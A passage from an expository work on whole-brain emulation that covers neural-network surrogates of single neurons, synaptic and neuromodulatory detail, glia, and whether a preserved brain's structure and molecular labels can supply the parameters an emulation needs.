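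In real dendrites, NMDA receptors can supply this extra current. They respond to glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, but pass much current only if the local voltage has already risen, so neighbouring synapses can reinforce one another. Inputs can also cancel each other out. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes human neurons in which the apical dendrite, the long branch that rises towards the brain's surface, fires when either of two input pathways is active but not when both are.

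A modeller may be able to capture these effects without a full compartment model. As *Dendrites and Efficiency* recounts, Poirazi and Mel showed in 2003 that a two-layer artificial network could predict the output of a pyramidal neuron, the main type of excitatory cell in the cortex. Units in one layer stood for the branches, and a final unit stood for the cell body. Two branch units would be enough for the imaginary neuron above, provided the modeller knew which branch each synapse was on, which electron microscopy records directly.

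### Deep networks fitted to a single neuron

Early two-layer models predicted a neuron's average firing rate, but not when each spike occurred. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) took on the harder task of predicting the output millisecond by millisecond. They ran a compartment model of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron from rat cortex, gave its synapses random input, and trained artificial neural networks to predict the model's voltage and spikes.

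A network with only one hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) could match an integrate-and-fire neuron, but matching the detailed neuron took seven layers with 128 channels each. The later journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers.

The seven-layer network explained 94.6% of the variance in the cell body's voltage. It also predicted spikes with an AUC of 0.991, meaning that it gave a random millisecond with a spike a higher score than a random millisecond without one 99.1% of the time. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the detailed model, a network with a single hidden layer did about as well, so most of the need for depth came from how these receptors respond to local voltage.

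They also modelled a single branch with nine synapses. Activating the synapses from the tip towards the cell body gave a different response from activating them in the opposite order, so a model of this branch has to preserve the order of its inputs. A network with four hidden units was enough to predict the peak voltages for different orders with a correlation of 0.99.

The number of layers is only an upper bound on a neuron's complexity, as Beniaguev and colleagues point out, because a smaller network might do the same job. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) presents a model that passed the same accuracy threshold with about 8,000 adjustable numbers, where the earlier network had needed about 10 million. The new model adds up the inputs along each branch and keeps a set of internal variables that fade over time. It needed 10 to 20 of these variables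 for accurate predictions, compared with the thousands of equations in a compartment model.

A network can have a high AUC and still make serious errors. A neuron that fires once a second is silent in 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds. If a network caught every spike but also predicted spikes in 1% of the silent milliseconds, it would predict about ten false spikes for each real one and could still have an AUC above 0.99.

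In *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023) simulated a hippocampal pyramidal neuron in an animal moving around a circular track. A two-layer model explained 96% of the variance in the neuron's voltage, but its errors were largest near the firing threshold. It missed spikelets, small voltage jumps that reach the cell body from spikes in the dendrites. Spikelets strongly affected when the neuron fired, but an AUC-type score did not show the difference between predictions made with and without them.

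Kim and colleagues then predicted the spikelets separately. Branch units with internal dynamics, which could respond briefly and then stop, were more than twice as accurate as units without them, but the best versions still explained less than 70% of the variance in the spikelets. A simplified model can therefore predict nearly all of the voltage accurately and still miss the small part that determines the spikes.

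All these networks imitated a compartment model, not a living cell. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (Ghafourpour, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for three classes of human inhibitory neuron, its network's voltages differed from the compartment models' by 1.7% to 2.7%, while the compartment models' voltages differed from real recordings by 13% to 24%. The network's error was also smaller on every other reported measure except how often a model stayed silent when it should have fired. The comparison is rough because there were only one or two recordings per cell, but it suggests that improving the compartment models may matter as much as improving the networks that imitate them.

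A network that replaces a neuron could still be part of an emulation. If the chosen level of detail is the neuron, the condition F = f requires the right spikes to pass between cells, but each cell's interior can be merely simulated. Beck and colleagues compromise by keeping the ion channels in the cell body and replacing the dendrites with one learned current. Their single-compartment model reproduced a many-compartment cortical neuron with as little as a tenth of the computation.

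### Simplified neurons in a working circuit

Errors in single neurons matter to an emulation if they change what the circuit does. *Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico* replaced every detailed neuron in a model of layer 4 of the visual cortex with an integrate-and-fire neuron. Most general trends in activity survived, but the model matched experiments less well. Perhaps the largest difference was in how strongly the circuit amplified its input.

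This result supports using simple neuron models for some purposes. *Computation of the electroencephalogram (EEG) from network models of point neurons* also says that integrate-and-fire networks capture much of the variation in visual cortex activity during natural viewing. But the wrong amplification is a systematic error. If one brain area passed signals on too strongly, the next area would receive the wrong input.

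Modellers can use detailed neurons only where detail matters most. The larger visual cortex model that Linssen and Koene discuss has 230,000 neurons. *Brain Modeling ToolKit* describes its detailed version, in which about 50,000 neurons at the core have compartments and channels and the surrounding ones are simpler integrate-and-fire neurons. Nobody has yet shown which neurons in a whole brain could safely be simplified in this way.

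### Synapses that tire and synapses that learn

A fixed strength is not enough to describe most synapses. At a depressing synapse, each spike uses up some of a limited supply of transmitter, so a second spike soon afterwards has a weaker effect. At a facilitating synapse, a recent spike makes release more likely, so the next spike has a stronger effect.

A model can represent synaptic depression with one variable, the fraction of the transmitter supply that is available. Suppose each spike releases half of what is available, and the supply recovers with a time constant of 500 milliseconds. The first spike at a rested synapse releases 0.5 of the full supply and leaves 0.5. After 50 milliseconds the supply has recovered to 1 − 0.5e^(−0.1), or about 0.55, so a second spike releases 0.27. If the second spike comes two seconds after the first, it releases nearly 0.5 again, so a model that gives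 the synapse a single fixed strength can't match both cases.

A model of facilitation needs another variable for the probability of release. Sandberg and Bostrom say that models of this short-term adaptation usually add one to three variables to each synapse. None of these variables is a count of molecules. Leaving out the adaptation would probably harm hearing, the control of movement and other functions that depend on the rhythm of incoming spikes.

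Long-term plasticity is necessary for forming lasting memories. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that an emulation whose synapses could not change would be severely confused and have anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new long-term memories. Ongoing neural firing might still let it remember a telephone number for a few seconds.

The simplest plasticity rules follow a suggestion made by the psychologist Donald Hebb in 1949, that neurons which fire together strengthen their connection. Such a rule can run with no stored value except the current strength. Another rule, called BCM after its inventors Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro, uses firing rates and can weaken synapses as well as strengthen them. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity uses the interval Δt between a spike in the sending neuron and one in the receiving neuron:

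Change in strength = +A e^(−Δt/τ) if the sending neuron fires first

Change in strength = −B e^(−Δt/τ) if the receiving neuron fires first

If A and B are both 1% and τ is 20 milliseconds, a sending neuron that fires 5 milliseconds before the receiving neuron strengthens the synapse by about 0.8%. If it fires 5 milliseconds after, the synapse weakens by the same amount.

The most detailed models of synaptic plasticity track more than 30 substances, and biologists have linked about 200 to the process. Sandberg and Bostrom note that many of these may do the same few jobs, such as starting a change, selecting which synapses change and maintaining the result. They think that models representing each synapse only by its strength are very likely too simple, but that a handful of variables would probably cover most of the observed effects. They consider it unclear whether a model needs the full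 chemistry.

Chemical noise complicates the choice. A dendritic spine, the tiny bump on which many excitatory synapses sit, holds so few molecules of some substances that chance can flip a chemical switch that would be stable in a larger volume. A model might need only the probability of a flip. Lasting changes also require gene activity, and as of 2008 nobody had established whether a model could reproduce every form of plasticity without it.

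Simulating learning may require more detail than simulating firing. In many simple models, one set of equations determines the spikes and another changes the synapses, so a modeller can treat the two separately. In realistic models, voltage, calcium and conductance affect one another at each synapse, so spiking and synaptic change are hard to separate. A point neuron could therefore predict spikes well but change its synapses incorrectly, because it has no local dendritic voltage to guide those changes.

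### The time steps that spikes and channels need

A model can also lose detail by averaging over time. Some neurons carry information in their firing rate, which a model can represent without individual spikes. But people recognise images faster than a neuron could signal an average rate, and spike-timing-dependent plasticity is sensitive to the order of spikes to within 5 milliseconds. A timing error of 10 milliseconds could weaken the synapse in the example above instead of strengthening it.

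Sandberg and Bostrom say the evidence that exact timing is essential is incomplete, but to be safe they assume an emulation needs time steps shorter than 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds. Ion channels open in about 0.1 milliseconds, so a model that includes them may need 10,000 steps per second of brain time. Tracking individual channels and enzymes would require steps 10 to 1,000 times shorter still.

A model can simulate slower processes in longer time steps. Gene activity, for example, changes over minutes or hours, so the model could update it far less often than a neuron's voltage, unless the model tracks single proteins.

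### Neuromodulators that change a fixed circuit

The stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters shows what a wiring diagram can leave out. Biologists know how its roughly 30 neurons connect. It drives a rhythm of about one cycle per second that moves the filtering part of the stomach, and a slower rhythm that moves the food-grinding teeth. Researchers can remove the ganglion and keep it alive in a dish.

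Since the 1980s, Eve Marder, Ronald Harris-Warrick and other physiologists have applied different neuromodulators to the stomatogastric ganglion, a small group of neurons that produces a fast and a slow rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. When they block the nerve that normally supplies modulators, the fast rhythm slows or stops. Dopamine, serotonin and a small protein fragment called proctolin each produce a different version of it, changing its speed and which neurons take part. Some neurons can even switch from one rhythm to the other. The physical connections stay the same throughout.

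These experiments rule out the idea that a connectome alone determines what a circuit does. They do not show that a model has to track modulator molecules. A modulator acts on receptors, which alter the cell's channels and synapses, so a model can represent it with its concentration c:

g = g₀ × (1 + a × c)

Here g₀ is a channel's usual conductance, and a is the channel's sensitivity to the modulator in a given type of cell. Real responses level off at high doses, which a curve with one or two more parameters can describe.

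A modulator can make a silent neuron fire by closing a few of its leak channels. The integrate-and-fire neuron described earlier stayed silent with a current of 0.19 nanoamps. If closing the channels raises its resistance from 100 to 110 megohms and its time constant from 20 to 22 milliseconds, the same current can raise the voltage by 20.9 mV, just past the threshold, and the neuron fires about 14 times a second. A model can capture this effect with one added number, but the modeller has to know which cells respond to the modulator and how strongly.

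Finding those sensitivities is harder than running the equation. One modulator can alter the effect of another, and 200 modulators make 19,900 possible pairs. Channel settings also vary between animals that produce similar rhythms (an example of degeneracy), so an average sensitivity might be wrong for an individual. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation would probably have to include all the modulatory interactions, because modulators affect mood, consciousness, learning and perception. In 2003, 150 to 200 receptors in the human genome had no known molecule that binds to them, so some modulators are probably undiscovered.

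Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025 that most current models leave out neuromodulation. Some of these models still work for limited purposes. The whole-brain fly model, for example, reproduces the known activity of certain circuits. But this is little evidence that such models can reproduce hunger, sleep or fear, because the modulators change in those states.

### Peptides and other signals that spread

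The worm *C. elegans* has a second signalling network that its connectome doesn't show. Many of its neurons release neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that drift to cells with matching receptors, whether or not a synapse joins the two. In 2023, Lidia Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues published a draft map of this network, built from data on which neurons make each peptide, which neurons carry each receptor and which peptides activate which receptors. The network was much denser than the synaptic one, and biologists had hardly studied some of its most connected neurons.

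The map of the worm's peptide signals shows which signals are possible, but not when a neuron releases a peptide or how much arrives. The number of links also depends on how far the researchers assume a peptide can travel. An emulation would need rules for release, spread and breakdown, but data to set them are scarce because modulators and peptides are even harder to record at scale than electrical activity. Peptides act slowly and over some distance, so a model could probably track the concentration of each one in each part of the worm and ignore single molecules.

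Other signals spread through the narrow spaces between cells. Sandberg and Bostrom cite simulations in which the dopamine from a single release was detectable up to 20 micrometres away, with a half-life of a tenth of a second. Nitric oxide, a gas that passes through membranes, can reach 100 to 200 micrometres. In one experiment, strengthening a synapse made others within about 10 micrometres easier to strengthen for the next ten minutes. A model that treated every synapse as isolated would miss this effect and might therefore form different memories.

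A modeller could track chemical signals by dividing the brain into small cubes and storing one concentration per chemical in each. With cubes 20 micrometres wide, a 1.4-litre brain would have about 175 billion cubes. Tracking 200 chemicals would take 35 trillion values, fewer than the brain's 100 trillion or more synapses. A coarser grid would be enough for nitric oxide, but a chemical that barriers confine to one spot would need a finer one. Hormones and nutrients that arrive in the blood are even simpler to model because their levels generally change over seconds or longer.

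### Gap junctions and electric fields

A model can treat the current through a gap junction as it treats the current between two segments of a dendrite:

I_gap = g_gap × (V_other − V_self)

A gap junction may need only one conductance, plus a rule for changing it if activity or a modulator alters the junction. If a model leaves gap junctions out, neurons that normally pull one another's voltages together might fire at different times. This would happen in a model of the crab's stomach rhythm, because gap junctions link the neurons that set its pace.

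In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom described gap junctions as relatively rare in mammals, though they occur in the retina and in the inferior olive, which sends signals to the cerebellum. Certain inhibitory neurons in the cortex also make the proteins that form them. Including gap junctions slows a model because coupled neurons must exchange voltages continuously, instead of sending a message only when they spike. The junctions are also hard to find because the membranes they connect are only about 2 nanometres apart.

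Neurons can also affect their neighbours through electric fields, without any junction. This ephaptic effect seems to matter mainly in particular places, such as the smell system and nerve bundles that have lost their insulation. If it mattered everywhere, a model could divide the brain into about 1.4 trillion cubes and store the field in each. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that this would take about 10 terabytes of memory, much less than the synapses would need.

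### Glia

Some glia wrap axons in an insulating layer that speeds up spikes, and a model can represent that with a shorter delay. Others, called astrocytes, surround synapses and control the chemistry around them. Astrocytes don't fire spikes, but waves of calcium spread through them, and they release chemicals that can excite or inhibit neurons.

Experiments published in 2025 identified a more specific role for astrocytes. Noradrenaline, a modulator that the brain releases during alertness and effort, weakens synapses in the mouse hippocampus. Katheryn Lefton and colleagues found that this effect depends on noradrenaline receptors on astrocytes, not those on neurons. Noradrenaline raises calcium in the astrocytes, which then supply adenosine, a chemical that makes neurons release less transmitter. Alex Chen and colleagues found a similar chain of signals in young zebrafish, which temporarily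 stop swimming when their efforts fail to move them forward. Interfering with the astrocytes' part in it changed how readily the fish gave up.

Astrocytes affect behaviour through the levels of noradrenaline, calcium and adenosine, which rise and fall over seconds, so three slow variables for each patch of tissue might be enough to model them. A modeller might even omit the astrocytes and program noradrenaline to weaken synapses after a delay. This would work in ordinary conditions but fail if a drug or disease changed the astrocytes.

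Such averages could be too crude for two reasons. Different parts of an astrocyte might act on different synapses, and a single calcium level for the whole cell would not capture this. Astrocytes may also respond to combinations of signals. Kevin Guttenplan and colleagues, also in 2025, found that in fruit flies one chemical signal can determine whether astrocytes respond to others. A model that added up the effects of each chemical separately would miss this, but another could include the interaction without tracking molecules.

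Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that an emulation would need at least ten times as much storage if glia processed information as finely as neurons do. The computing load would grow by a smaller factor. Calcium signals in glia take seconds, so the emulation could update them every tenth of a second, a thousand times less often than ion channels.

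## Whether a preserved brain's structure reveals how it works

Even a simplified model needs numbers. Each point neuron needs a threshold and a resistance, each synapse needs a sign and a strength, and a model that learns needs a rule for changing those strengths. In a human emulation, nearly all of these numbers would have to come from dead tissue. The claim that a complete structural scan of one brain can supply them rests on four premises:

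1. The images show whether each synapse excites or inhibits.
2. The size and shape of a synapse determine its strength.
3. A neuron's shape and position reveal its type, and its type determines how readily it fires.
4. The structure also reveals the rule by which each synapse changes with use.

If all four are true, the scan determines how the brain would have responded to any input, apart from the effects of activity under way at death. The argument still holds if some of the data comes from other brains. For example, a modeller could measure how a synapse's strength depends on its size in living mice, then apply that rule to a dead brain, as long as the scan shows the sizes.

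### Excitation and inhibition

The first premise has the best support. In mammals, electron microscope images show a dark band of protein, the postsynaptic density, on the receiving side of a synapse. This band is much thicker than the one on the sending side at asymmetric synapses, which are mostly excitatory, and about as thick at symmetric synapses, which are mostly inhibitory. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* reports that the two kinds also differ in size in the human entorhinal cortex, where asymmetric synapses have an average area of 0.119 square micrometres and symmetric ones 0.071.

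Fly synapses are harder to sort by eye. In 2024, Nils Eckstein and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to predict which of six transmitters a fly synapse releases from its appearance in electron microscope images. Its predictions were right for 87% of individual synapses and, when combined across each neuron's synapses, for 94% of neurons. Combining them helps because a neuron's synapses usually release the same transmitter. But if the errors at different synapses were independent, a majority vote among 11 synapses would be right more than 99% of the time. The actual figure of 94% suggests that the errors cluster in particular neurons, which more images of the same neurons would not fix.

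Knowing a connection's transmitter does not always settle its sign (whether it excites or inhibits), because the effect also depends on the receptor. Glutamate usually excites neurons in mammals, but the whole-brain fly model treats it as inhibitory. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, that model also counts dopamine and serotonin as excitatory, a simplification because each can have either effect. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model built from measured wiring whose success depended heavily on having the right signs.

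### Synapse size and strength

Large synapses are likely to be strong, for two reasons. A larger postsynaptic density holds more receptors, and *Glutamatergic Dysfunction and Synaptic Ultrastructural Alterations in Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder* cites evidence that larger synapses are also more likely to release transmitter when a spike arrives.

The most direct test is to measure the strength of a connection in living tissue and then find the same synapses under an electron microscope. Holler and colleagues did this in 2021 with pairs of connected pyramidal neurons in slices of mouse cortex. They found that strength increased linearly with synapse area, so a synapse with twice the area would on average be about twice as strong.

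The relationship looks different at the calyx of Held, a giant synapse in the hearing pathway. *Structure–function relation of the developing calyx of Held synapse in vivo* compared strength in living newborn animals with the area of contact that contained transmitter-filled vesicles, the small packets from which a synapse releases its transmitter. The best fit was:

strength = 6.8 × area^0.35

Here, strength is how fast the input raises the receiving cell's voltage, in volts per second, and area is in square micrometres. Doubling the area increases the strength by only 27%, so a modeller who applied the linear relationship from mouse cortex to the calyx would badly overestimate the strength of its largest inputs. The curve may also change with age, since three of the four synapses from the older pups were stronger than their area predicted. Each type of synapse may need its own curve, measured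 at the right age.

Even the right curve gives only an average. A simple model of a synapse's mean response shows why:

mean response = n × p × q

A synapse has n sites that can each release a vesicle. When a spike arrives, each site releases one with probability p, and q is the response to one vesicle. If two synapses have the same n and q, but p is 0.2 at one and 0.8 at the other, the second is four times as strong. The second also weakens more when spikes arrive in quick succession, because it uses up its vesicles faster.

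An image can help to estimate n, and receptor numbers are a guide to q, but p depends on molecular machinery that an ordinary electron microscope image barely shows. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* reports that responses in connected neurons in rat cortex varied 20-fold but correlated only weakly with the number and position of their synapses. The researchers concluded from simulations that most of the variation came from differences in p. The link between size and p may reduce this problem, but nobody has shown that it removes it.

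Researchers also disagree about n. Another study of rat cortex found one release site per synapse, whereas Holler and colleagues estimated an average of at least 2.7. In the rat studies, the dye that marked the cells hid the details of their synapses, so the researchers could not check whether synapse size explained some of the variation.

### Silent synapses

Some synapses barely respond to a spike even though the sending neuron releases transmitter. They have voltage-dependent NMDA receptors but few or no AMPA receptors, which carry most of the fast excitatory current. If other inputs raise the voltage at the right moment, the NMDA receptors open, and the synapse can then gain AMPA receptors and start working normally.

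Sandberg and Bostrom warn that silent synapses look like active ones in micrographs. A modeller who assigned strength by size alone would add connections that were not working when the brain died. Leaving silent synapses out would also be wrong, because learning could quickly turn them into working connections. If they tended to be small, the model would give them little strength and the error would be modest. But a model that turned on many silent synapses would excite its neurons too much, and this error would not average out.

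### How many bits a synapse holds

How precisely the brain sets a synapse's size matters, as well as what that size indicates. Bartol and colleagues estimated this precision in 2015 using pairs of synapses that one axon makes on the same dendrite in rat hippocampus. Both synapses in a pair receive the same spikes and share nearly the same history, so any difference in their sizes is a rough measure of how imprecisely the brain sets them. The dendritic spines that held the paired synapses typically differed in size by about 8%, while spines in the whole sample varied about 60-fold.

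A 60-fold range has room for about 26 steps of 17% each, and Bartol and colleagues concluded that the brain could distinguish about 26 sizes. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of sizes:

log2(26) = 4.7 bits

In 2024, members of the same group used a different statistical method and found 24 sizes, or between 4.1 and 4.6 bits. This is close to the earlier estimate, but both estimates come from one part of the hippocampus and describe size rather than strength.

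Size could be precise and still be a poor guide to strength. If two quantities follow bell curves, as the logarithms of synapse size and strength roughly do, and r is the correlation between them, one carries this much information about the other:

information = −½ log2(1 − r²)

For the calyx of Held, r was 0.8, so area provided about 0.74 bits of information about strength. Sorting every synapse correctly into a strong half and a weak half would take one bit. Providing 4.7 bits would require a correlation above 0.999. The calyx figure is probably too low for the cortex, because it includes measurement errors and comes from immature synapses. Still, even a strong correlation can leave a lot of uncertainty about single synapses.

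On the other hand, an emulation may not need 4.7 bits. *Synaptic Size Dynamics as an Effectively Stochastic Process* describes experiments that followed fluorescent proteins at synapses in rat and mouse cortical neurons for 15 to 24 hours. Synapses changed size spontaneously, but large ones tended to shrink and small ones to grow, so the overall distribution of sizes stayed stable. Repeated measurements of synaptic strength showed a similar tendency. If a synapse drifts by 20% in a day and the animal still behaves normally, an emulation that gets its strength wrong by 10% has made an error the brain evidently tolerates. This applies Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard to the strength of a single synapse, and it makes the second premise easier to satisfy. A systematic error across all synapses would still be a problem.

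### Excitability and the rules of learning

The third premise is harder to support from images alone. The ion channels that determine a neuron's excitability are too small to identify in a standard electron microscope scan, so a modeller has to infer them from the cell's type. This can work on average, since electrophysiologists have recorded from many types of cortical neuron and published typical values, but small deviations can matter. The integrate-and-fire neuron in the previous section went from silence to about 14 spikes a second when its resistance rose by a tenth, and a neuron's resistance can rise that much without any visible change in its shape.

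The fourth premise has the least direct evidence. An image shows the result of past learning but not the process that produced it. A synapse that grew as it strengthened yesterday and one that has been large for months may look the same but differ in how easily they change. A modeller would therefore have to take the rule for how each type of synapse changes from experiments on other brains, and use the scan to identify each synapse's type. A synapse's size might help to set its rule. *Glutamatergic Dysfunction and Synaptic Ultrastructural Alterations* notes a proposal that small synapses are the preferred sites for strengthening, while large ones hold lasting memories, though the spontaneous changes in size are evidence against this proposal.

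### Different parameters, similar activity

Adjusting the unknown numbers until the model behaves like a normal brain is an unreliable way to fill the gaps, because different settings can produce the same behavior, a property called degeneracy. In 2004, Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron model of the fast rhythm in the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, each with a different combination of neurons and synaptic strengths. About 4 million produced something like the right rhythm, and about 450,000, or 2.2% of the total, met every criterion the researchers had taken from recordings of real animals. Some of these successful versions had very different synaptic strengths and ion channels from one another.

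Larger model networks can also do the same job with different synaptic strengths. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* examines 47 model networks of the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that helps keep similar memories distinct. All 47 did this acceptably, but their synaptic strengths varied widely. In one of them, a whole class of excitatory neurons called mossy cells never fired, yet the network performed much like the three others that the researchers compared it with.

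On an optimistic view, exact values do not matter much. *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* discusses "sloppy" models, whose behaviour is sensitive to only a few combinations of parameters. If brains are sloppy in this sense, an emulation could get most individual values wrong and still behave correctly, provided it got those few combinations right.

On a pessimistic reading, a modeller cannot infer from behaviour which values a particular brain had. Those values matter, since nearly 98% of the lobster models failed the full test. Using average values is risky too. Suppose a circuit works when the product of two conductances is 4, and one animal has conductances of 1 and 4 while another has 4 and 1. The averages are 2.5 and 2.5, whose product is 6.25, so a model built from them would fail although both animals are healthy.

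Degeneracy is a problem only when a scan measures some of the relevant parameters and the rest have to be guessed, because a full set of parameters produces only one pattern of activity, apart from noise.

### A network with known wiring and unknown neurons

A two-neuron network shows what wiring alone leaves open. Neurons A and B excite each other, and a scan has established that each connection has a strength of 0.5. The scan has not established the gains a and b, which say how strongly each neuron responds to its total input. When A receives an outside input of 12, the firing rates settle at values that satisfy:

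A = a × (12 + 0.5B)

B = b × 0.5A

If the gains a and b are both 1, A fires at 16 and B at 8. If a is 0.5 and b is 2, both neurons fire at 8. The same wiring fits both networks, so it can't determine A's firing rate.

B fires at 8 in both cases because its rate depends only on the product of the gains, a × b. If B controls a muscle and the outside input always arrives at A, the separate gains don't affect behaviour, as the optimistic reading of degeneracy suggests. But if the input of 12 arrives at B instead, B fires at 16 in the first network and at 32 in the second. So two networks that behave identically under familiar conditions can behave differently under new ones.

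A researcher could resolve the ambiguity by recording both neurons during the first input and working out both gains. She could also record only B, using the first input to find the product of the gains and the second to find b. Because she knows how the neurons are connected, she could then infer the other neuron's gain from its effect on B.

The same principle applies to larger networks. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarises theoretical work showing that a fixed wiring diagram often permits many patterns of activity, but that recordings from a small subset of the neurons can be enough to identify the correct one. Researchers create an artificial "teacher" network with known parameters, give a "student" network the same wiring, let it adjust its unknown parameters, and check whether its activity matches the teacher's. A student trained only to perform the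 teacher's task can succeed even if its internal activity differs from the teacher's, so researchers have to check neurons that the student was not trained to match.

This result depends on knowing the wiring. Without it, a model fitted to a small sample of recorded neurons can reproduce their activity through the wrong mechanism, even if its general design is right. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a related pattern in 3,400 artificial networks trained on four tasks. More complex tasks made the networks' activity more alike but their connection strengths less alike. The demands of a rich environment might therefore constrain a brain's activity without determining its synapse strengths.

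Lappalainen and colleagues show that predicting neural activity from connectivity is more likely to succeed when wiring is sparse, meaning that each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others, as in real brains. A missing connection between two neurons helps because it rules out a direct synaptic effect between them.

None of this establishes how many neurons researchers would have to record in a person. An artificial teacher and student obey the same equations, whereas a brain may contain processes that its model lacks. The amount of data needed also depends on how many values are unknown. If all neurons of one type share the same gain, a few recordings per type might be enough. If every neuron has its own gain, recordings from about a hundred neurons would have to constrain some 86 billion unknown gains, and most of the brain's neurons would be too far from the recorded ones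 to affect them measurably.

### Activity and wiring from the same mouse

The MICrONS consortium, which began in 2016, provides the largest mammalian dataset of this kind. Its researchers recorded activity in a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched videos, then preserved the tissue and imaged a cubic millimetre of it with electron microscopes. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the recordings cover about 75,000 excitatory neurons in 14 sessions over six days. The images contain an estimated 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses. By January 2025, people had corrected the tracing of only about 1,700 axons.

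Neurons' activity partly predicts their wiring. In 2025, Zhuokun Ding and colleagues reported that neurons responding to similar visual features were more likely to connect, even after accounting for how often their fibres came close enough to do so. Earlier work in mouse visual cortex had found that the strongest connections join the neurons with the most similar responses. These are statistical tendencies, so two neurons that respond alike may still not be connected.

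Predicting activity from wiring is the test that matters for emulation, and it is harder. *How synaptic strength, short-term plasticity, and input synchrony contribute* cites a study of ferrets in which a neuron's visual preferences depended on the combined weight of all the synapses active at once, and the strongest ones alone did not predict them. A scan that captured the large, strong synapses but missed many weak ones could therefore get a neuron's preferences wrong.

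*Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (Ito, Haufler and colleagues, 2026) combined electron microscope wiring data with measurements of synapses, cell types and activity in a model of about 67,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex. After training on brief responses to moving stripes, the model reproduced the typical behaviour of different cell types and coped with contrasts and natural scenes that were not in its training. This is good evidence that realistic wiring, cell types and a little recorded activity together can produce a model that generalises. It doesn't show that wiring alone is enough, because training adjusted the model's connections to fit recorded activity. The study also tested the model against benchmarks for cell types, which are easier to match than the individual neurons of one mouse.

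Another model shows why accurate predictions of neural activity are weak evidence about structure. Eric Wang and colleagues trained an artificial network on 900 minutes of recordings from mouse visual cortex, without giving it a wiring diagram. It predicted how individual neurons would respond to new videos. Once it had been trained on eight mice, the researchers could reuse its core for other mice by fitting only the parts specific to each animal. The model needs recordings from every neuron it predicts, and a human emulation would not have those recordings.

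In a decisive test, researchers would build a model from a mouse's brain scan and from rules learned in other mice, then compare its predictions, neuron by neuron, with recordings from the scanned mouse that had been kept hidden. The cubic millimetre is less suited to this test because it is only about 0.2% of the mouse's brain, and many axons enter it from outside carrying signals that the scan does not show. If the predictions were wrong, the cause could be these missing inputs rather than a lack of information in the structure. A fly or a young zebrafish would avoid this problem because its whole brain can be scanned.

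### What molecular labels could add

Many of the missing values depend on molecules that electron microscopes barely show. Expansion microscopy can show some of them. Technicians embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water, which pulls the tissue's molecules apart while roughly preserving their arrangement. An ordinary light microscope can then resolve details that were too close together before, and antibodies carrying fluorescent dyes mark chosen proteins. These labels are called molecular annotation.

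In 2025, Tavakoli and colleagues used a version of expansion microscopy called LICONN to expand mouse brain tissue about 16-fold. They could distinguish features about 20 nanometres apart sideways and 50 nanometres apart in depth, enough to trace neurons about as accurately as with electron microscopy. In the same tissue they labelled one protein found on the sending side of synapses, another on the receiving side of excitatory synapses, and a third on the receiving side of inhibitory ones. With these labels, researchers can tell whether a synapse is excitatory or inhibitory without guessing from its shape. The team also labelled connexin-43, a protein in the gap junctions of astrocytes, which electron microscopy often misses.

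Tavakoli and colleagues then trained software to predict where some of these proteins were from the structural image alone, and its predictions were accurate on tissue not used in training. If this works for other proteins, technicians could label a small sample and infer the rest. The result also supports the claim that anatomy carries molecular information. But the proteins they predicted mostly mark where a synapse is and whether it is excitatory. It might be much harder to predict the amount of a potassium channel in a membrane that looks the same with or without it.

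Different labels would help with each premise. Labels for AMPA and NMDA receptors could distinguish silent synapses from active ones and improve estimates of q. Labels for proteins at the release sites could help estimate n and p, while labels for ion channels and neuromodulator receptors could help estimate a cell's excitability and its sensitivity to each neuromodulator. Labels for enzymes involved in learning might show how ready a synapse is to change.

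The number of proteins that researchers can label in one sample is still limited. In 2024, Kang and colleagues imaged more than 20 proteins in one piece of mouse brain by staining it repeatedly and aligning the rounds of images to within 25 to 39 nanometres. But mammals have dozens of kinds of potassium channel alone. Identifying a protein also doesn't show what it is doing. A receptor may be stored inside the cell rather than at the surface, and a small chemical tag can change how easily a channel opens. Researchers would need to calibrate the brightness of a label against measurements in living cells, as Holler and colleagues did for the size of synapses and their strength.

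### Whether living recordings are also needed

The argument that structure and molecules are enough is that, apart from the activity under way at death, any difference in how two brains responded must have come from a physical difference between them. If preservation keeps that difference and a scan can detect it, an emulation does not in principle need recordings of the living brain. The brain also tolerates some error, so the values inferred from the scan need only be close enough in the combinations that affect how it responds.

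Zanichelli and colleagues propose training models to predict function from structure and molecular labels, using small animals whose brains have been recorded, disturbed and scanned. Researchers would then apply what they learned to mammals, whose brains are too large to record in full. The mouse would be the critical test of whether the predictions still hold.

The argument for recording the living brain is that inferring function from structure takes many steps, and images may not reveal errors in them. A rule learned in flies may not hold in people, and one learned in mouse cortex may not hold in the human brainstem. Preservation may also destroy or move some of the molecules that matter. If a model then behaved strangely, its makers would have no record of the original brain's activity to help them find which values were wrong. Even a scan of the living brain too coarse to show single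 neurons could reveal that the model amplified signals too much in a particular area.

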